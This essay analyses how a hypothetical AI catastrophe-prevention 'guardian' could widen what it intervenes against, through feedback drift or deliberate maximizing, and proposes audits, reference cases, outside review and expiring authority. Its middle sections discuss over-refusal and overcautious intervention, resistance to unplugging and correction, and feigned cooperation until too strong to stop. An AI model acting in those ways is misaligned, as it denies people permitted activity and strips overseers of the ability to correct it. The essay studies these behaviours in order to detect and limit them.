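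Officials would probably supply most of the ratings. They can read the case files, so they're better able than the public to notice a weak case for intervening, but the public will blame them for a miss. An official who would lose her career over a missed attack but hear nothing about 50 closed laboratories would give misses much more weight relative to false alarms than society does, and the reward model would learn her weighting. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that bias from raters' own state can pass into the reward model and grow during training. If fear is such a state, ratings collected in the month after an attack could shape the guardian's decisions for years.

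Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training produces more sycophancy when the person who writes a prompt also rates the replies, since people favour answers that match what they already believe. They didn't test this. If they're right and the same holds for a guardian, the official who reports a suspicion shouldn't also grade the guardian's response.

The amateur biologist whose experiment the guardian stopped is most like the refused chatbot user, and she would certainly complain. But an Arena voter sees the other model's reply next to the refusal and knows what the refusal withheld, while the biologist can't show how her experiment would have turned out. A real plotter would protest just as loudly, so overseers have a reason to discount everyone's complaints.

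Chatbot users whose requests are refused can turn to a competitor. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, estimated from Arena votes that the stricter moderation of proprietary models lets lower-quality open models compete for risky prompts. A company whose model refuses too much loses customers, which gives it a reason to correct itself even if it ignores every complaint. An AI guardian with worldwide authority would have no competitors, so it would lack much of the pressure that has kept chatbots from becoming ever more cautious.

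### When a lower threshold is right

The caution that feedback rewards can be justified. If a missed catastrophe is 10,000 times as bad as a needless intervention, the best threshold is 0.73, and a guardian that flags 23% of harmless events is behaving correctly. Overseers who started with a threshold of 1.5 would be right to lower it to 0.73 if they learned that an engineered virus could kill ten times as many people as they had thought.

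But overseers with the old cost ratio produce the same threshold if they hear of only one false alarm in ten. The guardian's decisions are identical in both cases, so inspecting them cannot distinguish the two. The cases differ in the feedback, and in whether anyone has counted the harm that the interventions did.

Rearranging the formula shows that, if the base rate hasn't changed, a guardian with threshold c treats a miss as 999 × e^(3 × (1.5 − c)) times as bad as a false alarm, or about 90,000 times at a threshold of 0. Overseers can compare the ratio implied by any threshold with one they wrote down beforehand. If it has risen tenfold, they can ask what made a miss ten times worse relative to a false alarm, and be suspicious of any reason that someone found only after the threshold moved.

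Rational caution should also ease when the danger falls. If a new vaccine made engineered viruses a tenth as deadly, the best threshold for biology would rise by 0.77, and a guardian that set its threshold by the harm its errors cause would start letting experiments through again. If the threshold had instead fallen because nobody reported false alarms, the vaccine would give the guardian no reason to raise it, since it wouldn't lead to more complaints.

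The formula treats the harm of a false alarm as fixed, but that harm increases as the category grows. Lowering the threshold from 1.5 to 0.73 adds about 3,000 false alarms for each additional threat caught. Lowering it further to about 0 adds roughly 27,000 for each, and the guardian then stops half of all harmless activity. When one laboratory is closed, its owner loses it, but colleagues can carry on the work somewhere else. When half the laboratories are closed, there may be nowhere else, so each further closure does more harm than the one before. The relative weights given to false alarms and missed threats may be reasonable for a small category, but they can't justify a very large one until someone has estimated them again.

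## Whether a wider category amounts to a wider mandate

A protective system that stops half of all harmless activity controls much of human life, whatever its mandate. In the usual argument about superintelligent AI, such a system ends up with similar control even though its category of catastrophe never changes. It tries to make catastrophe as unlikely as possible, and because almost everything people do slightly changes the odds, it has a reason to control almost everything they do.

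### Why a maximizer would expand

Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, explains the logic with the broom that Mickey Mouse enchants to fill a cauldron in the film *Fantasia*. A broom programmed to maximize its expected score has no reason to stop, even though filling one cauldron sounds like a modest job with a clear end. If it is 99.9% sure the cauldron is full and has resources to spare, it will use them to raise that probability, perhaps by fetching more water in case there is a leak.

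"Prevent catastrophes" is open-ended in the same way. Suppose a guardian scores 1 if the century passes without a catastrophe and 0 if it doesn't, so its expected score is the probability of a safe century, say 98%. If closing one biology club would raise that probability by one in a million, the guardian would close it, because nothing in the score counts against doing so. It would also help the less warlike candidate win an election. If 10,000 measures of this size were available and their effects added up, they would cut the risk from 2% to 1%. The guardian could do all this without classing a biology club or an election as a catastrophe.

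Human missions sometimes grow like this. The United States sent troops to Somalia in late 1992 to help get food to the starving. By the following summer the operation was under the United Nations, and its troops were hunting a warlord whose forces had killed 23 peacekeepers. The hunt looked like a means to the original end, so the mission grew without anyone redefining famine.

The obvious fix is to penalize the guardian for its interventions. If a catastrophe counts as much as M needless interventions, a measure is worth taking only when it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 1/M. Closing the biology club is exactly at that threshold when M is one million, and the guardian closes it when M is ten million. However, a guardian whose only goal is to prevent catastrophes gives no weight to anything else, so its M is effectively infinite. The short list of goals was meant to keep the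 guardian modest, but it also leaves the guardian no reason to hold back.

Capping the goal may not help either. In an essay for the IEET (the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies), John Danaher quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on an AI that has to make only a million paperclips. It can never be certain that it has made them, so it keeps making more to cover the tiny chance of a mistake. Even if it could stop at 95% certainty, it might get there in a way no human would have chosen. Danaher says he doesn't know what to make of these possibilities, which I think is fair, since nobody has a system to test them on.

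The argument also implies that the guardian would protect itself and gather resources. *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that almost all advanced systems would do so. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) gives the example of a robot that cares only about winning chess games. It would try to stop anyone from unplugging it, because it could no longer win games, and it would break into computers to get more processing power. The guardian would likewise resist being unplugged, because it could no longer prevent catastrophes. Goertzel replied to the 2008 paper that its arguments were mainly evolutionary and applied to AIs competing with rivals of similar strength, which his Nanny would not have. That reply doesn't address the chess example, where the robot's only opponent is a person trying to unplug it, or the example of the broom, which has no rival.

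### Whether an advanced AI would be a maximizer

These predictions are about a coherent expected-utility maximizer, an agent whose choices can all be described as maximizing expected value under one consistent set of preferences. The coherence argument is the standard reason for expecting advanced AIs to be like this. According to this argument, an agent whose choices don't fit that pattern is liable to pursue dominated strategies, which leave it worse off in some respect it cares about and better off in none. Advanced AIs won't do that, the argument goes, so their choices will fit the pattern.

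Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that the pattern excludes no behavior. As AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains, whatever an agent has done, some utility function ranks that history above every other. Even a guardian that closed a random laboratory every Tuesday would count as coherent. So coherence alone doesn't make a system pursue goals in the ordinary sense. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* grants that Shah's argument is technically sound but holds that it misses an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behavior. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also argues against Shah. The "force" in her title is weaker than a logical requirement, but it may be enough for the usual argument.

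*There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) disputes an earlier step. The often-cited theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern shows that an agent's choices fit expected-utility maximization if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms, and it doesn't mention dominated strategies. One axiom, completeness, requires that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. People often violate it. Someone might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and still have none if the egg came with a dollar. If they had been exactly indifferent, they would have preferred the egg with the dollar. Thornley calls this lack of preference without indifference a preferential gap.

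An agent with such gaps seems easy to exploit, because it could end up with an option that it likes less than one it refused. Suppose a guardian has no preference between stopping an experiment and letting it run, but would rather compensate the biologist if it does stop it. It might refuse to stop the experiment with compensation, to keep its choice open, and then stop it without compensation. The agent can prevent this by never choosing an option that it likes less than one it has already refused. Thornley argues that this policy never makes the agent act against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the choices it will face.

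A guardian of this kind might also have no preference between closing a biology club and leaving it open, and, as with the dollar, a one-in-a-million gain in safety might not give it one. It would then not need to pursue every small reduction in risk. Some critics answer that agents with gaps in their preferences would benefit from committing to fill them, and Thornley replies that this holds only for agents that choose short-sightedly. This dispute bears on whether a guardian would expand its reach to reduce small risks, but not on whether its category could widen.

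### The argument from drift

The argument from drift has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The guardian intervenes only against what it classes as a catastrophe in the making.
2. It learned that category from examples and feedback.
3. A learned category can widen without anyone deciding to widen it.
4. The guardian intervenes against whatever its category covers.
5. So the guardian's interventions can spread without anyone deciding that they should.

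This argument doesn't require the guardian to have consistent preferences. The guardian might stop an experiment on Monday and allow an identical one on Tuesday, but if retraining lowers its threshold on average, it will still intervene more often.

The guardian doesn't need to plan far ahead either. It has to estimate what an experiment might lead to, but not how closing the laboratory today will affect its own position next year. A moderation filter that can delete posts meets all the conditions, with "harmful post" in place of "catastrophe". It scores one post at a time and has no aim for the website as a whole, yet a retrained version can delete posts that the old one left up.

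### How well the premises hold

The guardian is defined as intervening only against catastrophes, so its category of catastrophe is the only limit on what it may act on. A real system would probably have other work. Goertzel's Nanny, for example, had a longer list of goals and could have taken on new tasks without any change in its category of catastrophe.

Writing a definition of catastrophe would not let the builders avoid a learned category. If they defined a catastrophe as any event that kills more than ten million people within a year, that would settle which past events were catastrophes. But the guardian has to act beforehand, so it must judge which of today's shipments might lead to ten million deaths, and it would learn that judgement from examples. The definition would still help, because the amateur biologist could ask how her experiment was supposed to kill ten million people.

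There is good evidence that a learned category can widen, since training on narrow sets of examples has made models refuse far more than their developers intended. Whether it will widen is much less well supported, because many of the shifts that researchers have measured in AI judges narrowed the category, and nobody has published a record of a deployed system's category of harm widening steadily over several generations. The argument therefore shows that a guardian's interventions could spread, but not how likely that is.

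The easiest premise to make false is that intervention follows the category, since people could require a human to approve each intervention. Suppose the guardian's threshold falls from 2 to 1, and its alarms rise from about 2,360 to 15,950. If officials apply the original standard to every case, they turn down everything that scores below 2, and the number of interventions doesn't change. But suppose they approve 95% of the real threats and a tenth of the false alarms, whatever the threshold. Interventions then rise more than fivefold, from about 310 to 1,680, even though the officials reject nearly nine alarms in ten at both thresholds, which looks like vigorous oversight.

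Review can therefore keep a wider category from becoming a wider mandate only if the reviewers have a standard of their own and keep to it. An office with time for 2,400 careful reviews a year will give each case much less attention if it receives 16,000. Officials who read a guardian's assessments every day might also pick up its bias, as Glickman and Sharot's participants did from their network. Some threats leave no time for review, and builders who exempt urgent cases would give the guardian a second category, "urgent", which could widen too.

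Goertzel gave his Nanny a different kind of check, a strong inhibition against doing anything that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about it in advance. This check applies to the Nanny's actions rather than to its category of catastrophe, so it could still work after the category had widened. It would protect popular activities such as driving, since most people would object to a ban. It might not protect uncommon ones such as keeping bacteria in a garage, because a majority might not object to a ban. The Nanny would also have to learn to predict what the majority would oppose.

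Strictly speaking, a guardian that closes harmless laboratories exceeds its mandate but does not widen it. Similarly, a customs officer who comes to think of romantic novels as contraband gains no legal power to seize them. If he seizes them anyway, the importer can appeal, and a court can correct his definition and order the books returned. The distinction between exceeding a power and having a larger one depends on that kind of review. If nobody can overrule the guardian about what counts as a catastrophe, its wider category is, in practice, a wider mandate. Otherwise, the closures are mistakes that can be reversed, though they may do a great deal of damage first.

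### What drift leaves out

Drift alone gives the guardian no reason to seek power. A guardian whose threshold has fallen will close more laboratories with the robots it has, but it won't build more robots to close even more, or hide its reasoning to prevent interference. If its overseers restore the old threshold, it will go back to using it. This makes drift less frightening than the scenario in the usual argument, and I think also easier to believe, because it requires much less of the machine.

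A system can have no reason to resist correction and still have no reason to keep correction possible. Soares discusses a system designed to be indifferent to whether its operators press a suspend button. It won't tamper with the button, but it will approve an update that deletes the button as dead code. A drifted guardian could be careless in the same way. If someone proposed to speed up its work by removing the officials who approve interventions, its category of catastrophe would give it no reason to object.

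A learned category of catastrophe could also widen to include interference with the guardian itself. Disabling a guardian really does make catastrophe more likely, so interference resembles the things the guardian is supposed to stop. Goertzel's Nanny had a similar rule from the start, in its mandate against technologies that could hinder it. If the category widened this way, the guardian would act against overseers who tried to correct it, much as it acts against a suspicious shipment. This would look like self-preservation from outside, but the guardian would be misclassifying its overseers, without any ambition of its own. Builders who knew of the danger could train against this particular expansion, which is easier than training against creep in general.

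### Protecting a goal from change

Omohundro calls the utility function the most precious part of a system. If someone tried to make the chess robot value checkers as well, it would resist, because it would then play less chess. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls this motive goal-content integrity and argues that an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later.

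This counts against the idea that a more capable guardian would drift more. Suppose the developers are about to retrain a coherent guardian on its own verdicts, and it foresees that its successor will spend half its robots on biology clubs. By the guardian's present standard, those robots would be wasted, and the successor might miss a real plague. The guardian therefore has good reason to warn the developers or ask for better labels. A filter that only scores cases would do neither, and the retraining would go ahead.

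But Bostrom restricts the goal-content integrity argument to final goals, and says that an intelligent agent will routinely change its subgoals as it learns. If the guardian's final goal is to prevent events that kill ten million people, its list of suspicious activities is a set of beliefs about how to achieve that. The guardian has reason to keep the list accurate, but no reason to protect it from change. This should correct a creeping category where evidence is available, though there is little evidence about the cases the guardian stops.

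The guardian would also need to know what its goal is. Bostrom suggests that humans often let their values drift because they don't know precisely what those values are. A guardian that learned "catastrophe" from thousands of labelled cases might be in the same position, with no clear record of where the boundary lay last year. Omohundro expects advanced systems to work out their own utility functions and write them down, which would solve this problem, but only for a system that is already advanced.

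Bostrom also lists exceptions. An agent might drop part of its goals if it used that part too rarely to justify the storage. A guardian trying to save memory might simplify its finer distinctions, such as the one between a dangerous culture and a harmless one that resembles it. That could make its category wider or narrower.

A system that protects its goals protects them whether or not they are right. Goertzel answered the objection that the Nanny wouldn't let people correct a mistake they later noticed in its goals. The order of events therefore matters, because a guardian might drift while it was still a simple system, become coherent later, and then defend the widened category against the people trying to restore the old one. Omohundro thinks that self-improving systems become more rational as they gain resources, so this order isn't far-fetched.

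Even if a coherent agent's category of catastrophe is right and stays fixed, the agent may regulate elections, laboratories and newspapers because each of them affects the odds of a catastrophe. Coherence would then have prevented an accidental widening of the category but led to a deliberate widening of the agent's reach. Whether that is worse depends on how much weight the agent gives to what its interventions destroy.

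### Telling drift from deliberate expansion

Both processes would produce a guardian that does more each year, but they should leave different traces.

| What overseers could look at | The category has drifted | The guardian is expanding on purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Cases it judged years ago | Some get a new verdict | The verdicts stay the same |
| What it newly acts against | Milder cases, or ones that resemble old threats | Whatever moves the odds most, including rivals and anything that limits its resources |
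| Why it acted | It scored the case itself as a threat | The case affects the chance of some other catastrophe |
| When it expects an inspection | No change | It may hold back until the inspection is over |
| When overseers undo the change | The old standard returns until something pushes it again | It looks for another way to the same end |

Suppose the guardian has closed a newspaper. If it would now also class last decade's newspapers as threats, though it once judged them harmless, its category has probably changed. If it still classes them as harmless and closed this one because the editor was campaigning to cut its budget, its category has not changed and it is pursuing some other goal.

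A changed verdict may also reflect a warranted expansion of the category, for example if the guardian has learned that a common laboratory technique is more dangerous than anyone knew. The guardian should then be able to cite the new fact. A coherent guardian would also revise its verdicts after learning such a fact, so a changed verdict rules out deliberate expansion only if the guardian learned nothing relevant between the two verdicts.

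A capable system could hide the signs that it is widening its category deliberately. In the passage that Danaher quotes, Bostrom imagines an AI that finds out what its programmers meant so that it can pretend to care about it until it is too strong for them to stop. Such an AI would readily accept small corrections, and might let overseers believe that its category had widened by accident. A powerful guardian's cooperation is therefore only weak evidence that it has drifted innocently, though an attempt to evade correction is strong evidence of something worse.

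Even resistance has a somewhat innocent explanation if the category has grown to include interference. Such a guardian would react when someone came to change its threshold, because it would classify that as a threat. It wouldn't have copied itself to another country the year before, or quietly befriended the officials who might one day vote to shut it down. Preparing for a correction that nobody has yet attempted requires a system that looks ahead to its own future, and category drift doesn't give a system that ability.

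## Ways to detect and limit the widening

Overseers can detect drift in a guardian's category by keeping old cases and checking whether the guardian still judges them the same way. They can also block some of the routes by which a category widens, but each remedy works against one or two routes and does little about the rest. Most of the evidence comes from chatbots, content moderation and experiments on people.

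### Judging each case alone

Earlier cases in a conversation can shift a model's next verdict, so a guardian should judge each case in a new conversation, as Temkit recommends for AI judges generally. Telling the guardian to keep its standard steady is probably a poor substitute, since people's categories widened in Levari's experiments even when they were warned in advance or offered a small prize.

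Companies put many cases in one prompt to save money. Xie and Alanwar cite research in which batches of 25 to 100 items cut token costs by more than 80% and accuracy by less than two points. But batching can reverse many individual verdicts while barely changing average accuracy. When Xie and Alanwar had models judge each batch in nine different orders and took the majority verdict, more than half of the reversals between batches remained. They recommend giving each ambiguous item its own prompt. The instructions are the same every time, so a system can process them once and reuse the result, which avoids most of the added cost.

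Sending only the uncertain verdicts to human reviewers wouldn't solve the problem. In one of Xie and Alanwar's examples, a model marked a student's answer correct when it judged the answer alone, but only partly correct when it judged the answer in a random batch. It was almost completely certain both times.

Widening can persist across conversations through changes in a guardian's weights or through past rulings that it consults. Overseers could block the second route by archiving only rulings on cases that people have reviewed without seeing the guardian's verdict.

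### Reference cases

A guardian that learns from its own verdicts needs outside labels to keep its threshold from shifting. The corrective term b in the retraining model represents these labels. They can come from a set of reference cases labeled by people who don't work beside the guardian or see its verdicts. Overseers keep the cases and labels unchanged from year to year.

Temkit's test shows why one careful labeller isn't enough. Temkit sorted 63 items into clearly acceptable, ambiguous and clearly unacceptable, then sorted them again a week later without looking at the first labels, and gave 95% of them the same label. Five paid outsiders then sorted the same items, and all five agreed on only 41% of them. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.69 for meals, 0.62 for forum comments and 0.28 for whether code was ready for production. Most of the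 outsiders found ten of the items Temkit had called ambiguous clearly acceptable. One person can therefore be very consistent about a boundary that others don't share, and a reference set from a single office would make the boundary look clearer than it is.

Judging which experiments might end in catastrophe is surely harder than judging meals, so overseers should keep every vote, not only the majority's, to show which cases were contested from the start. Every few years, new people could label the same cases under the original instructions. If they, like the guardian, find more threats than the first group did, the human standard has moved, and the guardian may only be following it.

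The training cases have to be different from the audit cases. Otherwise a new version could memorize the audit cases and drift on all others.

### An audit with 1,000 cases

Suppose the overseers collect 1,000 borderline cases, and each new version of the guardian judges all of them, one at a time, before release. The first version flags 20% and a later one flags 25%. If the two sets of verdicts came from unrelated samples, the standard error of the difference (the typical size of a gap that arises by chance) would be

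√(0.20 × 0.80 / 1,000 + 0.25 × 0.75 / 1,000) = 0.0186

The gap of 0.05 is about 2.7 standard errors. If the category hadn't changed, a gap that large would turn up less than once in 100 audits.

This calculation ignores that both versions judged the same cases. Suppose 70 cases went from unflagged to flagged and 20 went the other way. The net change is still 50, but its standard error is only about √90, or 9.5 cases, so the gap is 5.3 standard errors. If 125 cases had gone one way and 75 the other, the gap would be 3.5 standard errors. Random reversals make drift harder to see, which is another reason to judge each case separately. Some reversals will happen even when nothing has changed, so the overseers should run the old version twice to find out how many.

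How far the threshold has fallen when the flagged share rises by five points depends on how the cases were chosen. If their scores have a standard deviation of 1, the threshold has fallen by about 0.17. In the running example, it would fall from 2 to 1.83, and the guardian would raise about 3,400 alarms instead of 2,360. If the overseers pick cases closer to the threshold, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the same fall raises the flagged share to about 31%, which is much easier to detect.

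Because the cases stay fixed, as the patients did in Fabiano and Haslam's comparison, a more dangerous world can't by itself explain a rise.

Comparing each version with the first one, as well as with its predecessor, can reveal gradual widening that yearly comparisons miss. If the share the guardian flags rises by one percentage point a year, consecutive versions differ by about half a standard error, which is too little for a yearly comparison to detect. After five years, the share would have risen from 20% to 25%.

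The overseers should also break the results down by field. Suppose 100 of the cases concern amateur biology, and the guardian goes from flagging 20 of them to flagging 60 while its other verdicts stay the same. The overall share rises only to 24%, a gap of 2.2 standard errors, but the gap within biology is more than 6 standard errors. With 20 fields, though, there is about a 60% chance that at least one will show a gap of more than 2 standard errors by luck, so the threshold for a single field should be higher.

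The measuring tools have to stay fixed too. Temkit's first program for classifying answers as "yes" or "no" was biased towards "no". Correcting the bias raised the estimated effect from 0.14 to 0.17 standard deviations on the same responses. Improving such a program between two audits could create an apparent drift or hide a real one.

### What the audit would miss

An audit can detect widening only in the kinds of case it includes. If the guardian started treating a technology from 2030 as a threat in 2031, an audit using cases from 2026 would miss the change. This is the horizontal expansion that matters most. A partial solution is to keep the first version of the guardian and have both it and the current version judge a random sample of recent cases. People would then review the cases on which the two disagree. A disagreement wouldn't prove creep, because the first version may know nothing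 about the new technology.

The borderline set also leaves out cases that nobody thought were borderline. In one experiment by Xue and colleagues, safety training led a small model to refuse nearly all grade-school maths problems, which no set of borderline threats would include. The overseers should add plainly harmless cases from many parts of life, where even a few flags would be a warning of widening.

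If a guardian consults past rulings, an audit should cover the whole system, including the archive. But if the archive contains the guardian's rulings on the audit cases, it can repeat them and look stable. Mazzoni and Failla faced the same problem in their tests of moderation systems and excluded each post from its own list of precedents.

A system that was deliberately widening its category of catastrophe might recognise the test cases and judge them by the old standard. Mixing the cases into its ordinary work would make them harder to recognise, but a very capable system might still recognise them.

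The audit also can't tell the overseers whether a change in the category was warranted.

### Finding the false alarms

The remedy for lopsided feedback is to correct false alarms as well as misses. This worked in Lyu's experiments and in chatbot training, where someone could check the answers. But a guardian's overseers would first have to find the false alarms.

Overseers could let a few borderline events go ahead at random. In the earlier example, where the threshold fell from 2 to 1.5, releasing 5% of the newly stopped events would show them about 220 harmless outcomes, enough to establish that nearly all the new interventions were unnecessary. It would also let through, on average, one real threat every two rounds.

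Nobody should accept that for a possible pandemic. The overseers could instead let the amateur run her experiment in a secure laboratory, where a bad result would be contained. That would cost more and wouldn't work for some threats, such as those to elections, but it would produce evidence about whether the experiment was dangerous, which is lost when a guardian stops it.

### Numbers in a written definition

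Lawmakers have already tried to define catastrophe in law. California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most advanced AI models will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of "more than 50 people" or to "more than one billion dollars" in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control.

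New York's RAISE Act originally had a different threshold, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) gives as 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion. Governor Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amended law adopts California's definition. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* sets the threshold at "more than fifty people" and doesn't count a fall in the value of shares as damage to property.

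The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* describes a draft federal bill with the same numbers and a much stronger consequence.

| | Deaths or injuries | Damage | Kinds of event | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act, first version | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | Weapons of mass destruction, autonomous conduct | Developers publish safety protocols |
| SB 53 and amended RAISE Act | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Expert help with such weapons, unsupervised crimes and cyberattacks, evading control | Developers publish frameworks and report incidents |
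| Anthropic's draft bill | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, AI beyond human control | Government can block a model's release |

New York's legislators roughly halved the number of casualties the definition requires, which is a vertical expansion. They also required a single incident, which narrows the category. Anyone can see both changes by comparing the two texts. The table also shows that a numerical definition can stay the same while the power attached to it grows. The figure of 50 people first triggered paperwork, and a proposal now uses it to trigger a ban. A guardian's charter would therefore have to fix both the definition and the power attached to it.

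The numerical thresholds leave little room for creep, but the wording around them could still widen. Neither law defines "serious injury". If courts came to include lasting psychological distress, as psychologists came to include it in trauma, many more events would pass the threshold of 50 people. It is unclear whether a computer worm that spreads for a year is a "single incident". "Evading the control" of a user could describe a model that copies itself abroad or one that ignores an instruction to stop.

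The phrase "foreseeable and material risk" matters most for a guardian, which has to act before anything happens. Neither law attaches a probability to it. In the running example, an event that scores exactly 2 has about a 1 in 220 chance of being a real threat, and one that scores 1 has about a 1 in 4,500 chance. A guardian could lower its threshold from 2 to 1 and describe the risk at both levels as material. Its charter could prevent this by setting a minimum probability, such as 1 in 200. The guardian would still estimate the probability itself, so it could still come to score amateur biology higher, but it would have to state a number that an auditor could challenge.

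A written definition also lets the overseers ask for reasons. Mazzoni and Failla counted a verdict as correct only if the system named the exact rule a post had broken, or correctly found that it had broken none. A guardian held to the same requirement would have to cite the clause the biologist's experiment fell under and describe how 50 people might die.

### Outside review and authority that lapses

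Outside review aims to keep a wider category from leading to more interventions, without changing the category itself. The reviewers should read case files with the guardian's verdict removed, mixed with files on events that it let through, so that they apply their own standard. If they would have stopped very few of the events that the guardian stopped, its threshold is lower than theirs.

Existing law offers only a rough model. *United States*, Tam's survey of American rules for advanced AI, reports that Illinois will require annual independent compliance audits from 2028. These audits check whether a company has kept to its rules. A guardian whose category had drifted might pass one easily, because it would be applying the rule as it now understood it. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk, but it doesn't give those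 third parties the power to reverse a decision, which reviewers of a guardian would need.

Drift persists unless someone acts to correct it. Making authority expire unless someone renews it reverses that default. New York's amended law includes a small example of such a rule. A large developer may not develop or operate its most advanced models in the state without a current disclosure statement, which it must renew every two years, or sooner if the ownership or the reported information changes. But the statement covers owners, addresses and contact people, so a developer can renew it without anyone asking whether its models are safe. Renewing a guardian's authority could become just as routine.

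Setting the guardian's authority to expire might work better one field at a time. Its authority over amateur biology, for example, would end after two years unless the overseers reviewed the latest audit results and the reviewers' findings and voted to renew it. The main danger is that authority might lapse by accident just before it was needed. A guardian that had come to treat interference as a threat might also resist the lapse, though the overseers would find that out on a date they had chosen.

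### Approving a wider category

All these measures make the category more stable, but a category that never changes will miss new threats. SB 53 already seems to have such a gap. Suppose a criminal used an advanced model to help shut down hospital computers and 1,000 patients died. On a plain reading, this would fall outside "catastrophic risk", because the model's expert help counts only for weapons of mass destruction, and a cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight.

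Delaying a good change can mean missing many real threats. Suppose a new kind of weapon produces 10 real threats a year, and they score only 1 on average because the guardian has never seen anything like them. With a threshold of 2, it catches one or two. If the developers could teach it to score them at 3, it would catch eight, so a year's delay means about seven more missed threats. Hasty approval also does harm. When the score for amateur biology rose without good reason, the guardian raised about 13,400 extra false alarms. If good and bad proposals are equally common, a year's delay is worse than a year of mistaken approval only if a miss is more than about 2,000 times as bad as a false alarm, which may well be true for a real catastrophe. But a mistaken approval can last for decades, while a delay ends when someone approves the change, and this is the best argument for giving every approval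 an expiry date.

Anyone proposing to widen the category should name the feature that the new cases share with the old ones, give the evidence for it, and list in advance the reference cases whose verdicts should change. If the developers then retrain the guardian to recognise a dangerous laboratory technique, its verdicts should change on the 60 cases that involve the technique and stay the same on the other 940. An audit can use this list to check whether the expansion was warranted or was creep, and it would also catch any over-refusal that the retraining caused.

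People disagree about who should approve changes to the guardian's category of catastrophe. If, as Yudkowsky hopes, a well-built AI would understand what its programmers meant, the guardian could widen the category itself. That is the fastest arrangement, but it leaves the decision to the system whose judgement is in question. Letting the guardian propose changes seems fine, since it may be the first to notice a new danger.

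Developers could decide what counts as a catastrophe, as they largely do now. Under SB 53, a large developer that makes a material change to its safety framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Critics can then challenge the change, but only after it has been made.

An agency would be more independent. New York's law makes an office in the Department of Financial Services responsible for implementing it. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* identifies the office as the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust. From 2028, the office must report every year and recommend any updates to the law. The final sections of *A. 9449*, the New York State Assembly's version of the amending bill, also let the office adopt rules to implement the law, and those rules might define "serious injury." But officials get blamed for missed threats, so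 an agency would probably approve expansions more readily than it removed them.

A legislature answers both to people harmed by a definition that is too broad, such as amateur biologists, and to people harmed by one that is too narrow, but it is slow. New York's amendments became law in March 2026 and take effect in January 2027. California seems to have left the definition of catastrophe to its legislature. Its Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of the models and developers the law covers, but this duty doesn't extend to the definition of "catastrophic risk". When making these recommendations, the department must consider whether people can tell in advance that the law applies to them and whether outsiders can verify it. Both would be good tests for any change to a guardian's category.

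Goertzel proposes inhibiting an AI from acting when a strong majority would object. One way to apply this idea is to ask the public directly, though a vote might do little to protect uncommon activities such as amateur biology.

A combination of these looks better than any one alone. An agency could approve an expansion within days, limited to one field and perhaps six months, and the expansion would lapse unless the legislature confirmed it. Narrowing should follow the same procedure, because a guardian that quietly stopped counting some weapon as a threat would be at least as dangerous as one that counted too many things as threats.
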